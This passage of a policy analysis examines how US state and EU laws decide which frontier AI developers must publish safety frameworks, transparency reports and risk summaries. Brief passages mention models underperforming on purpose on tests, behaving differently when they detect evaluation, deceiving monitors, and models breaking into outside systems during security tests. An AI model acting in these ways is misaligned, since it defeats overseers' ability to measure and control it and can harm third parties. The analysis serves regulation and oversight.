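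Designation is meant to reach models like DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024. It performed close to the leading models of the time, but its published size and training data imply that training it took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU's threshold, so the presumption does not apply. The Commission would have to use benchmark results and user numbers to justify designating a model like this.

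The Commission had announced no designation under Annex XIII by the end of 2025. It could not fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2, 2026, so it had little reason to start a contested case before then. The act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, which developers and journalists can check for later designations.

The weakness of designation is that a developer cannot tell in advance whether the law will cover it. The act reduces this problem a little by letting a designated developer ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new and detailed reasons. I think the uncertainty is tolerable in a disclosure law, provided that a numerical rule covers most cases and designation is used only for the exceptions. A regulator with a small staff could not designate every model, and would be slow if it tried.

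### Testing before anyone knows who is covered

Under a capability test, unlike a compute threshold, no one knows whether the law applies to a model until someone has built and tested it. If the law applies the test to everyone, thousands of small companies must run expensive evaluations to show that they have no duties. Some duties also matter before testing is complete. A thief can steal the weights of a half-trained model, and employees may be using a new model internally before evaluators finish testing it.

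The best reply is to match each duty to the time when the information becomes available. A transparency report is due at release, so a result shortly before release is early enough to determine whether the developer must produce one. Duties covering security and internal use need an earlier trigger, and compute can serve as one. Developers can also forecast a model's general performance from smaller versions, although forecasts of specific dangerous abilities are less reliable.

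Results also depend on how hard the testers try. A model may fail a task on its own but complete it with a web browser, a code interpreter or more computing time. A model that solves a task on 20% of single attempts will solve it at least once in ten independent attempts about 89% of the time (1 − 0.8^10), and a company could truthfully report either figure. A legal test therefore has to specify the number of attempts, the tools, the computing budget and the version of the model, including whether testers remove its safeguards first. Alternatively, the law could count the highest score that any competent tester obtains, which would give a developer a reason to test its model thoroughly before others do.

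A coverage test gives some companies a reason to want low scores, even though high scores usually help sell products. A developer near the line could test the model without useful tools, or train it to do badly on the tested subject in a way that a little fine-tuning would reverse. The market limits this for general abilities, because a company can hardly advertise a model as excellent at programming and report to the regulator that it is poor. But no customer will expose a hidden ability to help with a pathogen, so tests for such abilities need secret questions and independent testers. Toh and Jain suggest a useful default for their tiers, under which a system that has not yet demonstrated its safety may go provisionally into the next higher tier until its developer supplies the evidence. A disclosure law could likewise treat a model as covered until credible results show otherwise.

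Outside testing does not fully solve the problem, because a model may behave differently when it detects a test. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), expects models to become more aware of evaluations as they improve.

Tests also go out of date. Questions leak into training data, and a benchmark that separated the best models from the rest in one year may be easy for most models two years later. A law that used a fixed score on that benchmark would then cover almost every developer. A legislature can reduce the problem by writing the purpose of the test into the statute and letting a regulator replace the questions. With a dangerous-capability evaluation, a fixed threshold may cover more companies each year because more of them have models that can help someone develop a weapon, and the public needs to know about that increase.

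### How far a score can be wrong

Even an honest, well-run test has sampling error. Suppose a law covers any model that answers at least 60% of a 200-question test correctly, and that a model's true rate, over all the questions the testers might have chosen, is 57%. The model should fall below the line. On average it gets 114 questions right and it needs 120. The spread around that average is:

standard deviation = √(200 × 0.57 × 0.43) ≈ 7 questions

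The gap of six questions is less than one standard deviation, and the model reaches 120 about 22% of the time. The opposite error is nearly as common, since a model with a true rate of 63% falls short of 120 about 17% of the time.

A developer can easily exploit this random error by repeating the test. If the developer of the 63% model takes five tests with fresh questions and reports only the lowest score, it has about a 61% chance of escaping coverage. The law can prevent this by requiring the developer to register each test beforehand and report all the results. Using more questions also reduces the error. With 2,000 questions, the 57% model would reach the line less than once in 200 tests. These calculations assume that the questions are independent, but real tests often contain groups of similar questions, which makes the error larger. Dangerous-capability evaluations may have only a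 few dozen tasks, because each one takes experts a long time to write and grade. With 30 tasks, the standard deviation of the score is about nine percentage points.

Raman and colleagues recommend setting thresholds with a margin of safety, but the same arithmetic shows that a margin would also cover more models that are below the line. Suppose the law excludes a model only if one exactly at the 60% line would have less than a 5% chance of scoring that low or lower. On the 200-question test, a model would then be excluded only if it answered 108 or fewer questions correctly. The 63% model would almost always be covered, but the 57% model would also be covered nearly four times in five.

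That tradeoff is reasonable for a disclosure duty. A company wrongly included has to write some documents and run some assessments, which is less harmful than leaving the public and the regulator without warning of a dangerous model. The tradeoff would be different for a law that stopped companies from training or releasing a model, because a wrong result could then deprive a company of its product.

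### The dispute over perplexity

In November and December 2026, the leading laboratories argued in public over a different measure of capability, called *perplexity*. Before a language model learns to follow instructions, its developer trains it to predict the next fragment of a text, a stage called pretraining. Perplexity measures how uncertain the model remains about the next fragment. A perplexity of 2 means that, on average, the model is as unsure as if it were choosing between two equally likely fragments. Developers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the *loss*. Lower values of both are better.

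On November 22, Pachocki published OpenAI's loss figures, which OpenAI calculates on internal computer code that it keeps out of training. He argued that developers should use this measure to compare models and inform shared safety standards. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives the loss as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and reports that models began solving open mathematical problems at about 0.76. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70, a perplexity of about 2 if the logarithms are natural. He proposed "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would not cross until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

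On November 30, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that laboratories agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). The Rupture Brief notes that their essay names no outside verifier or government overseer.

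The exchange was about the pace of development, and nobody in it proposed perplexity as a test of which companies must disclose. Perplexity is still worth considering for that purpose because it would correct a known fault in compute thresholds, which miss gains from using compute more efficiently. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a commentator from the evaluation group METR who considers perplexity much better than compute alone, since much of the recent acceleration seems to come from such gains.

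Jared Kaplan replied for Anthropic on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but listed three drawbacks to basing a limit on it. Loss does not reflect gains from reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. Developers can change the measured loss by changing how they train or how they format the test. A cap on loss would also push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous.

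His figures support the first objection well. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news summary, sets them out beside scores on Anthropic's internal index of capability:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but their scores differ by 15.5 points. A law that covered models with a loss below 0.90 would have included GPT-4.5 and left out o3, even though o3 scored 12 points higher. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

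The companies' losses also can't be compared with each other, because each company measures on its own code. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, adds that Anthropic divides text into more fragments per word than OpenAI, which lowers the uncertainty per fragment. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 300. If one company splits the passage into 250 fragments and the other into 375, they will report losses of 1.2 and 0.8 per fragment. Dividing by the number of characters instead removes this difference. Measuring every model on the same text would be harder, since someone would have to keep that text out of every company's training data and run it through unreleased models.

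Loss doesn't capture the effects of reinforcement learning, which seems a decisive reason not to use it alone as a coverage test. The state laws count post-training compute, but a loss threshold would again leave post-training out. Loss could serve as an early trigger for testing, alongside compute. Kaplan himself favours combining several measures, which oaoage lists as overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

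### Using compute to decide who must test

A law can avoid some of these problems by combining a compute threshold with a capability test. LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, told California's working group that compute thresholds are an excellent first filter and that capability evaluations are a promising complement. Under a combined test, a developer whose planned training run passes the compute threshold would have to protect the model's weights, run specified tests and send the results to a regulator. Only developers whose models also reach the capability threshold would have to publish a framework and full transparency reports.

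The compute threshold in such a law can be much lower than 10^26, because crossing it only creates a duty to test. With a threshold of 10^25, the firm in the earlier example, with $600 million in revenue and a 9 × 10^25 model, would have to test. So would the start-up with no revenue, unless the law kept a revenue exemption. DeepSeek-V3 would still fall below the threshold, so a combined test also needs a power of designation or a lower threshold.

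A drafter also has to choose whether a developer must meet both tests or only one. If the full duties require both high compute and a high score, the capability test can only remove models from coverage, and an efficient developer below the compute line still remains uncovered. If either is enough, the law covers efficient developers with dangerous models, but it also still covers large models that turn out to be harmless. Toh and Jain use the second approach, assigning each system to the highest tier that any of their measures indicates. The EU's act is similar, since a model can qualify through compute or designation.

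The "either" rule fits disclosure better because including a harmless model imposes little burden. But it requires evidence about models below the compute line, which almost no one currently has to produce. Under SB 53, only large frontier developers must assess dangerous capabilities, and the law already covers them. Regulators would have to fund some testing of smaller models themselves, starting with those whose weights are public.

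### Who can change the threshold

The Reason Foundation argues that SB 53's value will depend partly on whether California keeps its definition of "frontier" up to date. An earlier version of the bill let the attorney general adjust by regulation which developers it covered. The Legislature removed that power in 2025, according to a California State Assembly analysis, and gave the Department of Technology the job of reviewing the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer and recommending changes each year. Only a new statute can change those definitions.

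The statute requires the department to consider similar thresholds in federal law and international standards, and to align with a federal definition where that fits the purposes of the act. The department must also hear from academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies. The statute favours simple definitions that let developers know early whether they are covered and that outsiders can verify.

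A capability test does badly on simplicity and early notice. It may be easier for outsiders to verify than a compute threshold, because anyone with access to a released model can run a benchmark on it. That advantage does not apply to models used only internally, because outsiders cannot access them.

The department's instructions also weaken the case for a lower threshold. The department must recommend definitions that apply to models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". As the leading companies train with more compute, that instruction is a reason to raise the 10^26 threshold or replace it with a relative test, even though efficiency gains are a reason to lower it. The Legislature's stated aim was to follow the frontier without burdening smaller companies, so the department could reasonably raise the threshold and leave dangerous models that are behind the frontier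 to a separate law.

The first recommendations are due by January 1, 2027. The California Department of Technology's web page for the review, *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, invited comments on the three definitions until June 1, 2026. The state's register of agency reports, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, showed no recommendations filed as of August 2026. If the Legislature acts on the recommendations in 2027, an ordinary bill would take effect in January 2028, when the 10^26 figure will be more than four years old.

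Other parts of the state government have moved faster. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations on November 18 from the Government Operations Agency, which includes the Department of Technology. They include baseline standards for all AI companies and a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. The baseline standards need no coverage threshold because they apply to every company, but the state would need a measure of when to use the cap, which would bring it into the argument between Pachocki and Kaplan.

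The European Union and South Korea can change which models are covered without a new statute. The European Commission can change the 10^25 figure, add benchmarks or amend Annex XIII through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects within three months, a period that can be extended. South Korea's government sets its compute threshold by presidential decree. New York and Illinois set the 10^26 figure in their own statutes, so a change in California would not affect them. If only California changed its threshold, a developer could need a framework in one state and have no obligations in another, and would have to repeat its calculations for each.

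## What must be published before and after a model's release

A developer's disclosure duties arise at different stages of a model's life. This example follows an invented developer, Larkfield, through a year. Larkfield had trained its first frontier model by the end of 2026 and had $700 million in revenue that year. It becomes a large frontier developer on January 1, 2027, the same day that New York's law and most of Illinois's take effect.

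| Date in 2027 | What Larkfield does | What it owes | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1 | Becomes a large frontier developer | Safety framework | The public |
| January 1 | Goes on operating in New York and Illinois | Statement of owners and contacts | Each state's regulator |
| March 15 | Releases a new model, Lark 1 | Transparency report, that day or earlier | The public |
| June 20 | Releases Lark 1.5, with more reinforcement learning | New transparency report, if the change is substantial | The public |
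| From August 2 | Lets staff use a stronger, unreleased model, Lark 2 | Summary of any assessment of the risk, normally every three months | The three states' regulators, in confidence |
| November 10 | Adopts a revised framework | New text and a justification, by December 10 | The public |

SB 53 has no grace period for newly covered companies, so Larkfield must have its framework on its website by January 1. A company whose revenue is approaching $500 million should start writing its framework well before December.

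### The ten subjects of a safety framework

The California Legislature requires a framework to describe how the developer approaches each of these:

1. Building national standards, international standards and industry best practice into the framework.
2. Setting thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and assessing models against them.
3. Applying safeguards according to the results.
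4. Reviewing the assessments and safeguards before it releases a model or uses one extensively in-house.
5. Using third parties to assess the risks and the safeguards.
6. Updating the framework, and deciding when a modified model needs a new transparency report.
7. Protecting unreleased weights from theft or tampering, by insiders as well as outsiders.
8. Recognising critical safety incidents and responding to them.
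9. Governing the company so that staff carry out all of these processes.
10. Assessing and managing the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

The word "approaches" leaves a lot of room. The fifth item does not oblige Larkfield to hire an outside evaluator, and a framework that said "we do all our testing ourselves" would arguably satisfy it. The statute also sets no minimum level of detail. These invented answers on three of the subjects show how far apart two frameworks could be:

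| Subject | Empty answer | Informative answer |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | "We use rigorous thresholds to identify models that may pose severe risks." | "A model reaches our second biological threshold if novices using it complete twice as many steps of our test protocol as novices using a search engine. If we cannot rule this out, we treat the model as having reached it." |
| Third parties | "We consult external experts where appropriate." | "An evaluator in which we hold no stake tests every new frontier model for at least 15 working days before release, including a version without safeguards. We publish its name and conclusions." |
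| Modified models | "We update our disclosures when a model changes materially." | "We publish a new report if post-training since the last one exceeds 5% of the model's original training compute, or if we remove a safeguard that the last report relied on." |

Real frameworks mix specific and vague statements. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in May 2026 to satisfy SB 53, sorts models into three tiers by how much they could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. The second tier's description specifies who gets the help (novices with a basic technical background) and the baseline for comparison (the tools available in 2021). An outsider can learn something from that, but the document gives no test score at which a model enters the tier. OpenAI also writes that it "may solicit and obtain input from external experts", so it could release a model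 that no outsider had examined without contradicting that statement.

The law gives developers a reason to prefer sentences like that one, because a large developer can be penalized for failing to comply with its own framework. If Larkfield promises its evaluator 15 working days and allows 12 because a rival is about to launch, it has broken the law. If it had written "where appropriate" instead, a violation would be very hard to prove. This incentive to be vague is probably the most serious weakness of the framework duty. Customers and researchers may reward a company for precision, but a lawyer reviewing the draft will usually see only the legal risk.

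Ziosi describes California as still having to choose, as it puts the law into practice, how detailed a framework should be. New York is better placed to insist on detail. The text in New York State Senate (2026) requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each of the same ten subjects. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* points out that New York's regulator also has broad power to make rules, which California's lacks. New York could therefore define "in detail" by regulation, and a developer that wanted a single framework for both states would have to meet New York's standard.

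### The transparency report

When Larkfield releases Lark 1, it must publish a transparency report with seven items that every frontier developer owes, whatever its revenue:

- the developer's website
- a way for a person to contact the developer
- the release date
- the languages the model supports
- the kinds of output it produces, such as text or images
- its intended uses
- any general restrictions or conditions on its use

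Nothing on this list concerns catastrophic risk directly, and a small developer could fit it all on half a page. A large developer must also summarise:

- the assessments of catastrophic risk that it carried out under its framework
- the results of those assessments
- the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved
- the other steps it took to follow the framework for this model

A developer can put all of this in a system card, the longer technical document that many companies already publish at release. The public is entitled only to summaries. Larkfield must publish the results of its biological tests in some form, but the statute does not specify whether "below our second threshold" is enough or whether the summary must include the scores.

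The report is due when a third party first gets access to use the model, which may be before the launch. If Larkfield lets outside evaluators test Lark 1 in February, the report isn't due yet, because access mainly for developing or evaluating a model doesn't count as deployment. If it then sells a preview to 50 customers on March 1, the report is due that day.

Lark 1.5 needs its own report in June only if it is "substantially modified", and SB 53 leaves that test to the developer's framework. Suppose the new version used extra reinforcement learning equal to 6% of the model's original compute. Under the informative answer in the table, Larkfield owes a new report. Under the empty answer, the company could release several stronger versions in a row and argue each time that the change was too small to count. A similar law could prevent this fairly easily by including a default test for developers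 whose frameworks lack a usable one.

### Summaries of risk from internal use

From August, Larkfield's engineers use Lark 2 to write code and run experiments. No customer has access, so no transparency report is due, but Larkfield must follow whatever procedure its framework describes for reviewing risks before extensive internal use. The statute doesn't define "extensively", so a careful framework would define it, for example by the number of staff with access or by whether the model can act without a person approving each step. OpenAI's framework covers internally deployed models only "in some cases", for risks from circumventing oversight, and doesn't specify which ones.

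Larkfield must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. Larkfield can choose another reasonable schedule by informing the office in writing, whereas in New York the regulator has to agree to it. Illinois's wording also mentions the agency's agreement, but it's unclear whether this applies to the schedule itself or only to later updates. Davis Wright Tremaine advises large developers to consider negotiating a less frequent schedule with New York. Reporting every six months, for example, would save some paperwork, but a company may replace its best internal model in that time.

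None of the three laws specifies what a summary must contain. To be useful to an official, a summary would have to identify the model, list the systems the model can reach and what it can do there without approval, describe the tests and their results, and report any attempt to get around monitoring. The duty also covers only "any assessment" the company makes, so a company that made none would have nothing to send. It would, however, have trouble showing that it had followed the tenth part of its framework.

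California limits access to the internal-use summaries to staff with a specific need to know. Its statute lets officials share incident reports and whistleblowers' reports with the Legislature, the governor, federal agencies and other state agencies, but does not include the summaries in that permission. New York's regulator may share the summaries with other government bodies at its discretion. If Lark 2 posed a national security problem, New York would have clearer authority than California to warn the federal government.

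### Changing the framework

A large developer must review its framework at least once a year and update it as appropriate. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new text with a justification within 30 days.

Larkfield adopts its revision on November 10 and can wait until December 10 to publish it. If it released a model on November 20, it could assess that model under unpublished rules while its website still showed the old ones. A drafter could prevent this by requiring developers to publish a change before relying on it, which would put little burden on anyone.

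SB 53's requirement that companies justify changes to their published frameworks matters more than the deadline for doing so. In 2025 xAI published a draft framework with specific capability thresholds, then removed them from the final version in August. Grok 4, released in July, had exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) reports this example and finds that several companies had weakened commitments without a clear explanation. Under SB 53, a company that removed thresholds from a published framework would have to publish its reasons. The law does not require the reasons to be good, but others could examine them.

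SB 53's 30-day rule covers only the document that serves as the company's framework under the law, and leading developers often have two. OpenAI has a Frontier Governance Framework and an older Preparedness Framework, which it describes as its own approach to the most serious risks. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework in August 2026, after its next model, Astra, came close to the highest threshold for cyberattacks. Based on OpenAI's description of the two documents, the 30-day rule applies to the Frontier Governance Framework, so it might not apply to that rewrite. Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 alongside its older Responsible Scaling Policy, which Stelling and colleagues judged more comprehensive.

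A company with two documents can keep its more ambitious commitments in the one that isn't legally enforceable. Anyone checking a developer's compliance therefore needs to know which document it has designated as its legal framework and whether that document incorporates the other.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

A framework and transparency report written for California will need few changes for New York beyond the extra detail. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* copies the ten subjects, but it delays the duty to publish a framework until January 1, 2028, without delaying the section on transparency reports. During 2027, Illinois therefore expects Larkfield to summarise assessments made under a framework that the state doesn't yet require. In practice, Larkfield will use its California framework.

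Illinois also requires large developers to provide the four summaries in a machine-readable format, so that others can verify claims about a model more easily. Larkfield could meet this requirement by publishing a structured data file alongside the system card.

In Europe, the fuller document goes to the regulator. Under the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a company that signs the code gives the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report by the time it puts a model on the market. The report describes the model, the assessment of its risks and the safeguards. Going by OpenAI's framework, it differs from a system card in that the company also documents why it considers the remaining risks acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would stop holding. No American state requires developers to document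 those conditions, which may be the most useful information for a regulator because officials can use them to decide what to watch for.

Developers must also update European model reports after release. OpenAI says it will update a report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risks has been materially undermined, for example by further post-training or a serious incident. It also decides every six months whether the reports for its most capable models need an update. It can skip the update if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if a more capable model is due for release in less than a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the code. In California, a developer does not have to update its transparency report until it releases a substantially modified version of the model.

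Larkfield can reuse much of its work for both California and the EU. OpenAI, for example, uses the same document as its framework under California's SB 53 and as the public summary of a fuller framework for the EU. OpenAI also writes that its Model Reports are "referred to as 'Transparency Reports'" under California's law. A company that treats the two reports as one document has to make sure that the public version includes everything California requires.

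### Redactions and records

The three states have the same redaction rule. A developer may remove what is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe the nature and justification of each redaction, as far as the underlying concern permits, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

If Larkfield tested Lark 1 on a procedure for growing a dangerous virus, it could remove the name of the virus and the steps of the procedure. To explain the redaction properly, it could write that it had removed experimental details from the biological assessment to protect public safety. None of the permitted grounds would cover removing the result because it looked bad. The statute doesn't say when the five-year retention period begins, so the safe course is to count from the day the company takes the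 document down. Illinois requires a developer to keep audit reports longer, for as long as a frontier model is deployed and five years after that.

The rule applies to documents that a developer publishes, so it gives Larkfield no right to redact the internal-use summaries it sends to a regulator. It also doesn't cover material that was never in the document. If Larkfield leaves the virus experiment out of its summary from the start, it has redacted nothing and owes no explanation, so a report can be incomplete even if it has no redactions. Larkfield should keep the full assessments behind its summaries, since it could hardly defend a summary's accuracy without them.

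### How good the published documents are

Stelling and colleagues scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the company. Scores ranged from 0% for a subject the framework never mentions to 100% for exemplary treatment, and firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "may consider". Two researchers did the initial scoring, and two others reviewed all 780 scores.

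Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A framework that combined the best existing answer to each criterion would have scored 54%, so most companies could improve a great deal by copying their competitors. The gap between this combined score and the median was widest in governance, at 75% to 20%. Seven companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. No company scored above 10% on looking for kinds of risk that nobody has yet identified, and all scored below 25% on saying how much risk they would accept.

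These scores don't measure compliance with SB 53. The benchmark is deliberately demanding, and a framework could score 18% and still address all ten statutory subjects. The scores also show only whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process works or whether anyone follows it. xAI, for example, had promised to share evaluation results and then released Grok 4 without a model card. The paper discloses that SaferAI, where the researchers worked, had helped write the third-ranked framework, from the Emirati company G42. For Anthropic, the study scored the voluntary policy of May 2025, not the document written for the new law. Only the finding about vague language holds despite these limits, because readers can check it against the quotations published with each score.

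*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) examined documents for five frontier models and 100 model cards from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. It found 947 different section names, and information about usage alone appeared under 97 labels. The paper then scored the documentation of 50 models using its own scheme of 23 subsections, which gave 45% of the weight to safety evaluation and critical risk. xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic scored about 80%, while most developers scored below 60%. Documents lost the most points on deceptive behaviour, followed by hallucinations and child safety.

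xAI did well here and scored only 16% in the other study. The two results are compatible, since one concerns what a company reports about a finished model and the other what it commits to doing in future. A reader who looked at only one of the documents could easily get the wrong impression of the company.

Scoring all 50 models cost less than $3, so a regulator could afford to run a similar check on every transparency report and have staff review the ones with gaps. The check would find missing sections but could not verify that the other sections are true. Illinois's machine-readable format should make such checks more reliable, as long as the state also sets common field names. Without them, developers could comply and still use 97 labels for the same thing.

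### The dispute over OpenAI's Astra models

The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, has twice publicly accused OpenAI of failing to follow its own framework. The first dispute, in February 2026, concerned the Preparedness Framework and the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune (2026) reported OpenAI's reply that it needed extra safeguards only if high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" an ability to operate independently for long periods, which it believed the model lacked. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the intent in the model's safety report. If a clarification changes what the framework requires, it is a material modification and needs its own published justification, separate from the safety report.

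The second accusation, in September, was about missing assessments for the GPT-5.6 preview released in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI's new framework names four categories of risk: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the system cards for these models assigned no risk tiers and had no sections matching the four categories. OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance. It said that it had published evaluations of the models under its Preparedness Framework, which remained the foundation of its approach, and that the new framework explained how its practices align with particular regulations.

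The legal framework promises less than the accusation suggests. OpenAI says it uses tiers "where appropriate and practicable", defines none for harmful manipulation, and never says outright that it will publish a tier for every model. For cyberattacks, OpenAI also disclosed most of the same information under a different label. Its *Path to Astra* announced that the model had reached the Preparedness Framework's "Critical" level, meaning that with the right tools it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. The legal framework's description of its third cyber tier is similar.

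The gap on loss of control is harder for OpenAI to explain. According to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework contains no assessment of that risk, so the published evaluations would not fill the gap. But the legal framework says that OpenAI currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from loss of control, and SB 53 requires a summary of every catastrophic-risk assessment made under the framework, including its results. If OpenAI made the assessment for Astra, it had to publish a summary; otherwise, it has to explain how it followed its framework. OpenAI might point to the qualifier "where appropriate and practicable", but that applies to the use of tiers, and the statutory duty to summarise has no such exception.

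## Disclosing security weaknesses without spreading them

More detail usually makes a safety framework or a transparency report more useful. A security weakness that nobody has repaired is an exception, because an attacker can use the same details as a customer or an official. How much to disclose, and to whom, depends on what is weak:

- *The developer's own systems.* A badly protected server could let someone steal or alter model weights.
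- *A model's safeguards.* The training and filters that should stop it from helping with dangerous requests may fail.
- *The model's behaviour.* It might, for example, deceive the people who monitor it.
- *Other people's products.* A model may find flaws in software or cryptography that its developer does not own.

A developer can often fix security weaknesses in its own servers within days, but it may never fully fix those in a safeguard, and it cannot fix those in another company's software.

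### What developers must disclose about the security of weights

SB 53, as the California Legislature passed it, requires a large frontier developer to describe its "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights". These might include encrypting every stored copy or requiring two employees to approve a transfer. The developer does not have to list open vulnerabilities or publish security test results, and it may redact details that would endanger its security. The word "unreleased" describes the weights, so the duty should also cover a model that customers use through the developer's servers if nobody outside the company can download it.

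The European Commission's code of practice goes much further, but the information goes to the AI Office. A company that signs the code must set a "Security Goal" specifying which attackers its defences should stop. These include insiders and outside groups roughly comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. The code also lists protections, such as a register of every device that holds the weights. The company's Model Report must describe all its security measures, explain how they meet the goal and include any available reports from independent security reviews, as far as confidentiality obligations allow.

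Those reviews may describe particular weaknesses, so European officials could learn of unfixed flaws that California officials would not, but the code contains no general duty to list them. Its five-day deadline for reporting stolen weights to the AI Office applies once a breach has happened or the company reasonably suspects one. The code also exempts a model from the security measures if a more capable model is already available for download, since a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker one.

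### Safeguards and dangerous behaviour

None of the three state laws requires a developer to report a newly discovered way around a model's safeguards. If a large developer finds a serious weakness before release, it may appear in the transparency report's summary of risk assessments, but finding one after release does not require a new report. A company that kept advertising its safeguards as effective after learning they had failed might break California's ban on materially false statements, but one that stayed silent might not.

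European law treats safeguards as partly a matter of security. Recital 115 of the AI Act lists "circumvention of safety measures" with leaks and theft among the threats a developer should consider. Under the code, the Model Report must describe the limitations of each safeguard, and a newly found weakness may be serious enough to require an update.

If a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, California requires an incident report only when the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a material increase in catastrophic risk. Deception in such a test would appear only in the developer's summaries, perhaps as one sentence. A European Model Report must contain all the evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Officials can see from these what the model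 did instead of relying on the company's description.

Some people may need to know about a security weakness before any regulator does. In July 2026 Anthropic discovered that its models had broken into companies' systems during security tests, after a contractor mistakenly gave the models internet access. It notified the contractor and the affected companies on a Monday and published an account later that week, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). That order seems right because the affected companies could look for damage and block further access before the account was published.

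### Does the Cyber Resilience Act fill the gap?

The state laws do not require a developer to warn the owner of software in which its model has found a flaw. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of hardware and software products, looks more promising. Since September 11, 2026, it has required manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities in their products and severe incidents affecting the products' security. Before then, companies' disclosure of vulnerabilities was mainly voluntary (Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues, *Get Ready*, 2026).

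According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, a manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of an exploited vulnerability or a severe incident, and a full notification within 72 hours. For an exploited vulnerability, the final report is due within 14 days after a corrective measure becomes available. For a severe incident, it is due within a month. The reports go through a single platform to a national computer security team and, except in very unusual circumstances, to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

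These rules set strict deadlines but cover few of the weaknesses that concern AI developers. According to the law firm Freshfields, a vulnerability counts as actively exploited only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it. The rules therefore don't cover a flaw found by an honest researcher until an attacker uses it. The duty to report also falls on the product's manufacturer. If a model from Larkfield, an invented developer, found a flaw in a hospital's scheduling software, Larkfield would not have to report it. The software's manufacturer would have to report it only after learning that attackers were exploiting it.

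It is also unclear how far the act covers AI models. The law firm CMS says the act covers software and hardware products together with their "remote data processing" solutions. That might include an app that customers install and that relies on a model on the developer's servers, but it is less clear whether it includes a model that people use only through a website. A developer that sells a covered product should decide in advance who judges when the company has "become aware" of a problem. Addleshaw Goddard, another law firm, warns that a customer's complaint or a media report can start the reporting period, and that the duty to report continues after the manufacturer stops supporting the product.

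Even confidential reporting spreads knowledge of a flaw. Manufacturers will often have to report before a patch exists, so the EU platform will hold a current list of Europe's most dangerous unpatched weaknesses. cyberresilienceact.eu's *A Newly Adopted Delegated Act Lets Authorities Hit Pause on Vulnerability Disclosure* calls such a registry an extraordinary target in the wrong hands. In exceptional circumstances, the national team that receives a report may delay passing it to its counterparts. A legislature that wanted similar reports about AI models could reduce the danger by asking only for the affected model, the severity, any sign of exploitation and what users can do, because the regulator rarely needs to know how to exploit the flaw.

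### Coordinated vulnerability disclosure, step by step

Software companies and security researchers already have a procedure for telling the people who can repair a flaw before telling everyone else. It usually runs as follows:

1. The finder confirms the flaw, touching as little data as possible, and records how to reproduce it.
2. The finder reports it privately to the company or volunteers who maintain the product. If they do not answer, or if the flaw affects many products, a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University can help.
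3. The maintainer reproduces the flaw and judges how serious it is.
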